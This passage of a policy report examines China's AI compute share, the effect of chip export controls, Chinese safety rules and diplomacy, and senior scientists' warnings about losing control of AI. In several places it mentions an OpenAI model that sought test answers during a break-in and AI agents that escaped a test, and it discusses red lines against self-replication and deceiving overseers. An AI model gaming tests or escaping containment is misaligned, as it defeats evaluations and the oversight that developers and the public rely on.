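Software used to be another obstacle, since most AI programs were written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Liang expected this to stop mattering within a year. AI can now rewrite much of the code, and a new programming language from Peking University makes the rest easier. He thought the main limit on Chinese chips was how many the factories could make.

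Memory is the tightest limit on China's supply of AI chips. A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits idle much of the time. Huawei has had trouble buying HBM abroad since the export controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese memory makers to expand fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. They can make chips on older processes, but with more defects and at a higher cost.

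Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that are running or under construction, according to Epoch AI data reported by Amanda Liang in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

### Does China have 10% of the world's compute, or 39%?

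Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing differ by a factor of four. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published the highest, giving China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31%, according to Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. In September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of computing capacity at 21%, against 46% for the United States. He expected China to reach 30% by 2030, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*.

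Epoch AI's estimate is lower still. Its researchers used customs records, which work well because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. They found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10% (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

| Source of estimate | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, cited by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing" | 39% | 31% |
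| Wu Hequan, cited by Li | Computing capacity | 21% | 46% |
| Epoch AI, cited by 何 | AI chips acquired since 2022, by number | 18% | Not reported |
| Epoch AI, cited by 何 | AI chips acquired since 2022, by computing power | 10% | 72% |

CAICT's 39% can't be a share of what Epoch AI measures. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves 29% for every other company and country.

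Much of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. Wu's "computing capacity" sounds broad enough to include ordinary servers, which China has in large numbers but which are nearly useless for training a frontier model. The age of the figures matters too. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the capacity that existed two years ago is about 9% of today's total, so a country could have had 39% then and be far behind now if it bought little afterwards.

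The two Epoch AI rows differ because Chinese buyers have relied on weaker chips. China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

The 10% figure is the most useful for judging the race to AGI, though it too has weaknesses. It compares chips by their top speed at arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method and warns that top speed alone doesn't show what a chip can do. The measure overrates chips with slow memory, so it probably overstates China's share. But the figure also leaves out some chips that China uses, because customs records don't show the true destination of smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Counting these chips could well raise China's share by a few points, but is unlikely to bring it near 39%.

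The gap was also growing. In the first half of 2026, the United States acquired 78% of new AI computing power.

### More electricity than it can use for AI

China has a large advantage in electricity. It generated 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States and 31.7% of the world's total, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its annual generation rose by 250 terawatt-hours in 2024. That increase averages about 28.5 gigawatts, enough to run 20 million H100s continuously. American companies sold about that many AI chips from 2022 to 2025.

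Cheap, readily available electricity makes inefficient chips less of a problem for China. If a Huawei chip needs twice as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same work, a Chinese data centre can usually get it. But cheap power can't make up for chips that Huawei hasn't produced, and China is short of chips for now.

The advantage would matter more if the constraints on either country changed. If American companies couldn't find enough power for their new data centres, their growth would slow however much they spent on chips. If Chinese factories solved the memory problem in the 2030s, China could put new chips to use very quickly.

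### What the shortage should cost in time

A simple sum converts a shortage of compute into a lag. Suppose the compute used at the frontier grows fourfold a year and China has a twentieth of what the United States has, which was Liang's estimate. China then reaches today's American level after *t* years, where 4ᵗ = 20:

*t* = ln 20 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 2.2 years

Liang also said China was two years behind, so his two numbers are consistent. With Emberson's growth rate of 3.3 instead of 4, the lag becomes 2.5 years. If the shortfall is sevenfold, as Epoch AI's national shares suggest, the lag is 1.6 years. All of these lags are far longer than the two to eight months that most tests of Chinese models have found.

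Part of the answer is that methods improve as well as chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, and Chinese labs learn these methods as fast as American ones do, then the frontier moves forward 3.3 × 3, or about tenfold, a year in terms of what compute can achieve. A country with a fixed share of the chips is then less far behind in time. The threefold improvement is an assumption, but it shows how much difference shared methods can make:

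| China's shortfall | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 3.3-fold, and shared methods improve 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 26 months | 30 months | 16 months |
| 7-fold | 17 months | 20 months | 10 months |

Ten months is close to the longest measured lag. For the lag to be four months, Chinese labs would have to perform as though they had nearly half as much compute as American labs.

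Several things could explain the remaining difference. Chinese labs copy American results and use their chips efficiently, and the tests leave out unreleased American models. Rented and smuggled chips give Chinese labs more compute than the national figures show. The national figures also overstate the compute that goes into any one American model, because companies such as Amazon and Meta use most of their chips to serve customers, and rival American labs split the rest.

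The calculation is crude. It compares countries, although companies train the models. It assumes that China's compute grows as fast as America's, which wasn't happening in the first half of 2026. Emberson's growth rate covers all the world's AI chips, and the compute used in the largest training runs may grow faster or slower. Above all, the calculation estimates ability from compute and known methods alone, so it can't predict when someone will find a new method.

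### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls have backfired. Chinese chip production grew faster as the controls tightened, and scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs to develop efficient methods, which they then shared freely. Some Chinese models now run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and developers have started training models on these chips too. Brookings notes that Zhipu built GLM-5, a capable coding model, entirely on domestic chips.

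Liang's behaviour supports this. He said DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips partly to help Huawei improve its software, and called the present a historic opportunity for Chinese chips. He would have had less reason to do either if he could have bought all the Nvidia chips he wanted.

But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up its first semiconductor "Big Fund" in 2014, and ChinaTalk reports that the third is worth $47 billion. Beijing restricted H200s after Washington had offered to sell them, so it is hard to argue that more American sales would have kept China dependent on American chips. Brookings warned in February 2026 that the controls would let Chinese chips take over the high end of the market, but Beijing was already reserving part of that market for them.

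The evidence that the controls slow China is more direct. Chinese developers say they lack chips, Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and the average Chinese AI chip is half as fast as the average elsewhere. The controls don't explain all of this, since Beijing's import limits also push companies towards weaker chips. But Beijing had no such limits on the memory and chipmaking machines that Huawei and its suppliers need most, and American export controls still cover both.

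Controls reduce China's compute now but may help Chinese chipmakers compete in the 2030s. Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman therefore think the right policy depends on how soon superintelligence comes. If AI is progressing quickly towards it, they would tighten controls at every step of chip production. Brookings accepted that reasoning but argued that progress had levelled off, so Washington could relax controls. American models then improved faster in 2026 than before, which removes the main basis for Brookings' conclusion, and its reasoning now supports tighter controls.

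For the race argument, controls that lengthen the American lead also allow a longer pause.

### Too few chips, or too little belief in AGI?

In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic took China's scattered, partly idle chips as a sign of weak belief in AGI, while the Believer blamed export controls. Enough data now exists to roughly test these explanations.

If China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The cluster Liang wanted for training one of the largest models would take about 100,000 of them (5%), and DeepSeek had 20,000 (1%). So DeepSeek, the company most committed to AGI, had too few chips for a frontier training run even though China as a whole had enough.

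That supports the Skeptic's view of the government, because the government could have equipped a frontier cluster by reserving one chip in twenty.

The same numbers don't show that Chinese developers lack belief in AGI. Liang said he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price and would ideally spend all the money from DeepSeek's funding round within six months. But most of China's chips belong to other companies, which need them to serve their own customers. Idle chips are hard to combine, so DeepSeek would gain little from, say, 1,000 Huawei chips that a local government bought in 2024 and isn't using.

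A plentiful supply of chips would be the clearest test of whether scarcity explains why China spreads them across hundreds of small data centres. If Huawei's output rose tenfold and the new chips were still spread this way, scarcity would no longer be a plausible explanation.

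## Do China's safety rules and diplomacy show a willingness to hold back?

China's government holds back AI products when it worries about the content they might show people. It has no comparable rule for dangerous capabilities. Its warnings about losing control of AI became much stronger in 2026, but they have come in speeches, voluntary guidance and Party articles. In September 2026 China rejected an American call to slow down. It has since agreed to talk to Washington about AI risks, but the terms are still vague.

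### From a statement of principles to a world AI body

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, his overseas investment programme. In it, China called for tests that grade AI systems by risk, asked developers to make their systems more predictable, and said AI should always remain under human control. It also urged countries, especially large ones, to be careful with military AI.

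China promised nothing in the initiative that an outsider could check. The text contains no limit on compute or capability, no deadline and no provision for inspectors. A typical line, quoted in Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), calls for continually improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, a standard that no developer could clearly fail. In the most pointed passages, which are about other countries, China objected to exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and coercive measures that cut countries off from AI. Washington had announced tighter chip controls one day earlier.

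Two weeks later, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named problems of control as one possible cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, cites the declaration in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But the declaration did not require any signatory to slow down, so China gave up no more by signing it than the United States did. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers signed a statement agreeing to work towards shared thresholds for models that pose severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

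China followed up the initiative with an action plan on 26 July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points are about development, such as infrastructure, data, open-source cooperation and help for poorer countries. The point on safety is more practical than anything in the 2023 initiative, because it includes sharing information about AI threats and responding to emergencies together. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same day, headquartered in Shanghai. Xi promoted it again at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found the organization's timeline, leadership and structure still unclear.

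At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, China released two more action plans, one on AI cooperation and one on AI ethics. Xi asked there how humans could get along with thinking machines. He compared AI to a champion horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters wrote that keeping AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles (这不是要给人工智能发展上枷锁).

### One Chinese word for safety and security

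The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI 安全 can therefore be about machines that escape human control, or about foreigners and dissidents who use AI against the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

Senior Party leaders had for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the context suggested they meant national security and Chinese ownership of the technology. Carnegie dates the first hint of a different concern to September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms. The committee wanted people to be able to stop an AI system at any time, and it wanted AI to always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

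Xi used the same words in Shanghai in July 2026, and they also appear in the 2023 initiative. The sentence is at least five years old, although it is the one that sounds most like a response to recent incidents. It has moved up from an expert committee to the president, which matters somewhat, but it has never come with an instruction to stop building anything.

### The rules that delay products

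China's binding AI rules mostly govern what AI produces. The most important are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator tests the model and decides when it may launch.

Baidu's chatbot Ernie shows how long approval can take. Baidu unveiled it on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public five and a half months later, on 31 August, in the first group of chatbots to get approval. Baidu may have spent some of that time improving the product, but the government was willing to make Chinese companies wait even though they were then far behind OpenAI.

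A 2024 technical standard sets the tests an applicant must pass. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank that covers 31 risks, beginning with threats to socialist values and state power, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive topic. The standard has one sentence advising care with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but no test for any of these behaviors.

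Later rules, summarised in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou Xuegeng, 2026), have the same emphasis. China has required labels on AI-generated content for just over a year. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges that whoever is at fault in an AI case normally pays, and that a provider is liable if it ignores a complaint that its model is generating material that harms someone's reputation or privacy.

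China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first national law of its kind with an article on AI. It commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. Zou, a law professor, sees this as a balance between development and safety. For operators who neglect their security duties and cause especially serious harm, the law also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), one five-thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in its first funding round.

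These rules show that Beijing is willing and able to slow its own companies even if this makes them somewhat less competitive, which answers one of the questions about China's independence. But the generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, and exempt models that a company builds and uses without offering them to anyone in mainland China. If AI starts to improve itself, it will probably do so on research tasks inside a laboratory, where these measures don't apply.

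### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is Chinese regulators' main document on the dangers of frontier AI. It comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and is now in its third edition.

The first edition, in September 2024, already included the possibility that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish their models, so a government rule restricting open-source models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

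The third edition came out in mid-September 2026, within days of Beijing's refusal to slow down. It covers autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

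The framework is not binding, so a company that ignores its advice on self-improving AI breaks no law. But Chinese regulators often start with soft guidance and enforce it later, as they did when they began judging chatbots against TC260's content standard. A future licence could therefore require tests for loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the internet regulator had been in no hurry to issue new binding laws and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

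| Document | Date | Binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | Content of services offered to the public |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes | Marks on AI-generated content |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, in general terms | State support, ethics and risk monitoring |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | No | Principles for all countries |
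| AI Safety Governance Framework, third edition | September 2026 | No | AI risks, including agents and self-improvement |

Other signs suggest that loss of control was a minor concern for officials until recently. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is a coalition of existing laboratories and think tanks, so the government did not have to pick one to lead. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the coalition's resources as limited.

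Leia Wang of Carnegie, quoted in The News International, says Chinese regulation is now shifting its focus from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. That would bring regulation closer to addressing the dangers that worry Amodei. Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

### What the security minister fears

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. In Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen starts by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition. He wants innovation to be the driving force and security "the baseline requirement".

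He then lists six risks. The order and details below come from Gelonghui's Chinese account of the essay (2026):

1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China use AI products. Hostile forces can cheaply mass-produce deepfakes, rumours and fake accounts, and so threaten the political system and its ideology.
2. **Hacking.** Models can find software flaws on an industrial scale. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
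3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use national security as a pretext to restrict chips and technology.
5. **Social order.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can spread prejudice, and the law lags behind the technology.
6. **War.** The side with better algorithms will see, decide and strike more accurately.

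Almost all the items on Chen's list are about people using AI against China or withholding it from China. The closest item to a machine acting against its makers is opaque algorithms. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he doesn't mention human extinction.

Several of the risks are reasons to go faster. If American models can break into Chinese power stations, China will want equally good models to find the weaknesses first. Chen cited the two American models for their abilities and did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The risks of monopoly and war are also reasons to go faster, since a country that fears exclusion and defeat will try to catch up.

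Chen wants to quickly establish a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants China to seize the initiative (抢占先机) while guarding its bottom line, and he doesn't propose slowing research.

The essay carries authority because Chen is the responsible minister, wrote under his own name in an official magazine, and built the argument around quotations from Xi. But it sets out priorities and doesn't order any company to do anything. It came out one day after Amodei's proposal, but it was less of a reply to him than the timing suggests, because Chen has ranked propaganda among the main dangers of AI for years. In an earlier article for the same magazine, he warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). In another,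 published the previous September, he called foreign pressure on China's technology industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*).

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Two months later, on 16 November 2026, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a very different warning, describing an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

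The translation matters, as it did with 通用人工智能. The usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of self-improvement) is 智能爆炸. The article uses 爆发, which can also mean a burst or an outbreak, and some Chinese readers took it in that looser sense. Under either reading, the warning describes an AI whose goals conflict with ours and threaten our survival, which is the standard loss-of-control scenario.

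Party publications changed how they wrote about AI risk within a few months. In June, Yang still told readers of a party magazine that AI is only a tool. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) explained in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, how a machine without malice could still do great harm. Zhong Yan used the example of the Hugging Face break-in, in which an OpenAI model went looking for the answers to a test, and also described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips.

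In the commentary, Zhong Yan wanted leading companies to develop AI prudently and add guardrails, but opposed refusing to build or use it. Zhong Yan blamed the accident partly on American policy for being too relaxed about safety, and criticised Europe for regulating too strictly. A Chinese official could accept all of that and conclude that China is the right country to build AGI.

The November article doesn't call for slowing down either, and its authority is open to dispute. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, and officials across the country study it, so its editors are careful with subjects this sensitive. But the journal prints both Xi's speeches and pieces by scholars and staff writers, and those pieces do not set policy. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own opinion.

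Company behaviour suggests that little has changed so far. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If officials had decided that an intelligence explosion could kill everyone, one would expect them to question these plans first. The article is only three weeks old, so they may still question them.

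### The proposal China refused

On 12 September, Amodei called for worldwide pacing, which he said would "require cooperation with China". In the same proposal, he aimed to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and he still supported export controls on chips.

China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He said Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and won't endanger it after spending years closing the gap. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discussed the refusal alongside Chen's essay from the same weekend.

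Beijing had an obvious reason to refuse, even if its officials share Amodei's fears. If both countries halved their rate of progress, a Chinese developer four months behind would need eight months to reach its American rival's current level, and China would still be short of chips. Agreeing would mean accepting permanent second place, which the people proposing the deal had told China was part of their aim.

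The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to an even-handed offer, which no American government has made. Trump opposed pacing the day after Amodei proposed it, and a few days later he called fears of extinction by AI a "hoax". If Beijing had accepted, its agreement would have been with a company whose government opposed pacing.

On the other hand, Beijing made no counter-offer. A government that badly wanted limits could have embarrassed Washington by proposing fairer ones, such as a cap on the size of training runs that applied equally to both countries. Instead, China has promoted its world AI organisation and the United Nations, and neither proposal includes a cap. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, found that many people in China regard AI doomsday warnings as remote and Western.

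### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have gone further with each other than either did with Amodei. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had last held formal talks on the subject in May 2024, under Biden. Writing in Foreign Policy shortly before the talks were due to restart, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University thought the talks could not end the rivalry but could manage shared risks and keep AI competition from causing a crisis.

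In late September the two governments agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The name uses Trump's new term for AI, so it doesn't imply that they will discuss superintelligence. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded politely, saying it "attaches importance" to the new term. It is unclear whether the two governments have held the dialogue yet.

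The incident channel could be useful soon. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and to work with China to stop it. The channel doesn't require either country to slow down, which probably explains why they could agree to it.

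Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This would extend a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

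"Guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone hotline to a limit on AI training. Trump had at least changed his tone, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". If American and Chinese officials agreed on shared tests for dangerous models and a requirement to hold back any that failed, that would be the first real evidence that China will restrain frontier AI for safety.

### Sincere concern, diplomacy or Party control?

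Much of China's safety talk makes sense as diplomacy. Developing countries are a natural audience for it, because China offers them AI and a seat in a new organisation while the United States restricts chip sales. China also complains about those restrictions in its safety documents. In a speech in Shanghai, Xi called for AI to be kept under human control and also urged countries to oppose putting one nation's security above others'.

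But diplomacy is a poor explanation for the documents that foreigners rarely read. TC260 writes its framework in technical language for Chinese companies and regulators, and *Qiushi*'s main readers are Party officials. The November article came out three days before Xi met Trump, so its editors may have wanted to prepare officials for an agreement on AI. Even so, the leadership would gain little by warning its own officials about a danger it didn't believe in.

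Concern for Party control best explains the binding rules. They take effect when a model is offered to the public, the approval tests begin with political content, and Chen puts political security first. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) also reads his essay as the work of a Party that worries mainly about keeping political control.

At least some of the experts who advise the government are probably also sincerely concerned about losing control of AI. That would explain why the framework added self-improvement in 2026, when AI agents had just broken out of a test. But China has given up almost nothing because of this concern so far. The government has not limited training runs, required tests for loss of control, or stopped companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

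Officials may be worried and still see no need to slow down, because they trust their power to intervene. According to the New York Times report, Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Su likewise thinks China's central authority may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. That confidence is reasonable for a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, but less so for an open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people all over the world have copies that Chinese officials can't switch off.

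The Party's desire for control also gives it a strong motive to stop an AI that might not obey it. If its leaders came to see self-improving AI as a threat to their rule, they could extend the licensing system from public chatbots to models inside laboratories, and companies would have to comply. They could do this without an agreement with Washington, even if they didn't believe AI could cause human extinction.

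## What do Chinese scientists' warnings about AI show?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have warned publicly that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Few have asked anyone to stop building AGI, and at least one would rather build better defences than slow down. Officials have adopted some of the scientists' language but very few of their proposed limits. Chinese AI companies have also signed safety promises, but they have seldom made large sacrifices for safety.

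### What the scientists signed

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese signatories at the release, and there are now at least four. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, then went on building more capable models. So a signature shows that someone accepts the risk, but not that they would slow down.

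The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced more detailed proposals. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, started these meetings in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The table lists the main request in each of six international statements from 2023 to 2026 and some of the signatories from China.

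| Statement | Main request | Some signatories from China |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan (Tsinghua University), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Jianyi Zhang (Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute) |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI, with registration of large models | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun (Beijing Academy of AI), Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister), Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
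| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety before release, emergency plans, research on verification | Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying, Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that countries can verify | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai (CAICT, the state research institute), Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
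| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

The Beijing signatories were the most specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and help
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
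- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of the above

The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain level of compute or capability. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. About half of the two dozen signatories worked in China, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

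The first red line allows AI to improve AI if humans approve it and take part. But Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the statement, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If that means training without human help, Zhipu is planning to cross that red line.

In Venice the signatories proposed requiring developers to make a "safety case" before deploying a very capable model, meaning a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". The signatories were therefore prepared to let that competition continue, at least for now. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could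 cause a global catastrophe.

The London meeting moved away from loss of control, which the participants mentioned as one of the broader challenges still ahead. They warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would have some of a state's hacking abilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Governments can probably agree more easily on stopping terrorists than on restraining their own laboratories.

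The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, comes closest to a call for a halt. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the statement. The institute also listed an AI executive named Peng Zhang. This may be Zhipu's chief executive, who has the same name, but the name is common and the institute did not give a company.

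The October statement is limited evidence about China for two reasons. It calls for a ban on superintelligence, so someone could sign it and still want to build AGI. Ya-Qin Zhang, for instance, does not dispute the goal of AGI. The proposed ban is also worldwide, and nobody who signed the statement promised that their own country would stop first. A Chinese scientist could support a worldwide ban and still want China to keep going until there is one, and many Americans take the same position about their own country.

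### Zeng Yi on AGI and superintelligence

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a conversation between Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, and Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators. Peng began by contrasting the enthusiasm with which people talk about AGI (通用人工智能) with how they talk about superintelligence. In the conversation, Zeng explained the difference between the two.

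Zeng called AGI an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses, according to the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). This is the strong meaning of the ambiguous Chinese phrase, and AGI in this sense didn't alarm him. He described superintelligence as more like a living being than a tool. He said it would surpass humans in every respect, might become conscious, and would often think and act in ways that people couldn't understand. If its goals differed even slightly from ours, its abilities could make that difference catastrophic.

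Developers usually make AI behave well by having people rate a model's answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Zeng also thought this method would probably fail with a superintelligence, which would need its own moral sense. He wanted developers to keep their safeguards even if they made a model less capable, and said it was better to "slow down a bit" than to rush into something irreversible.

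That is a clear request for caution, and it appeared in China's most official newspaper. But it would restrain a race to AGI very little, because a government could agree with everything Zeng said and still build AGI as fast as it could. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, so someone would have to stop AI development in between, and Zeng did not explain who would do that or how they would know when.

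Zeng was gloomier at a forum in Beijing on 4 July. According to the news site Guancha, he said there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct, because nobody has yet found a way to stop AI exploiting human weaknesses. He thought that no AI could ever be mathematically proven safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. AI agents are meant to make decisions for their users, so following this advice would hurt Chinese companies' products much more than a ban on superintelligence would.

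### Safety without slowing down

Most of the other prominent scientists want more work on safety while AI development continues. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research organisation, has changed his emphasis the most. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain", and wondered whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 he compared AI to a sharp spear that called for a stronger shield, and preferred speeding up defences to slowing down AI.

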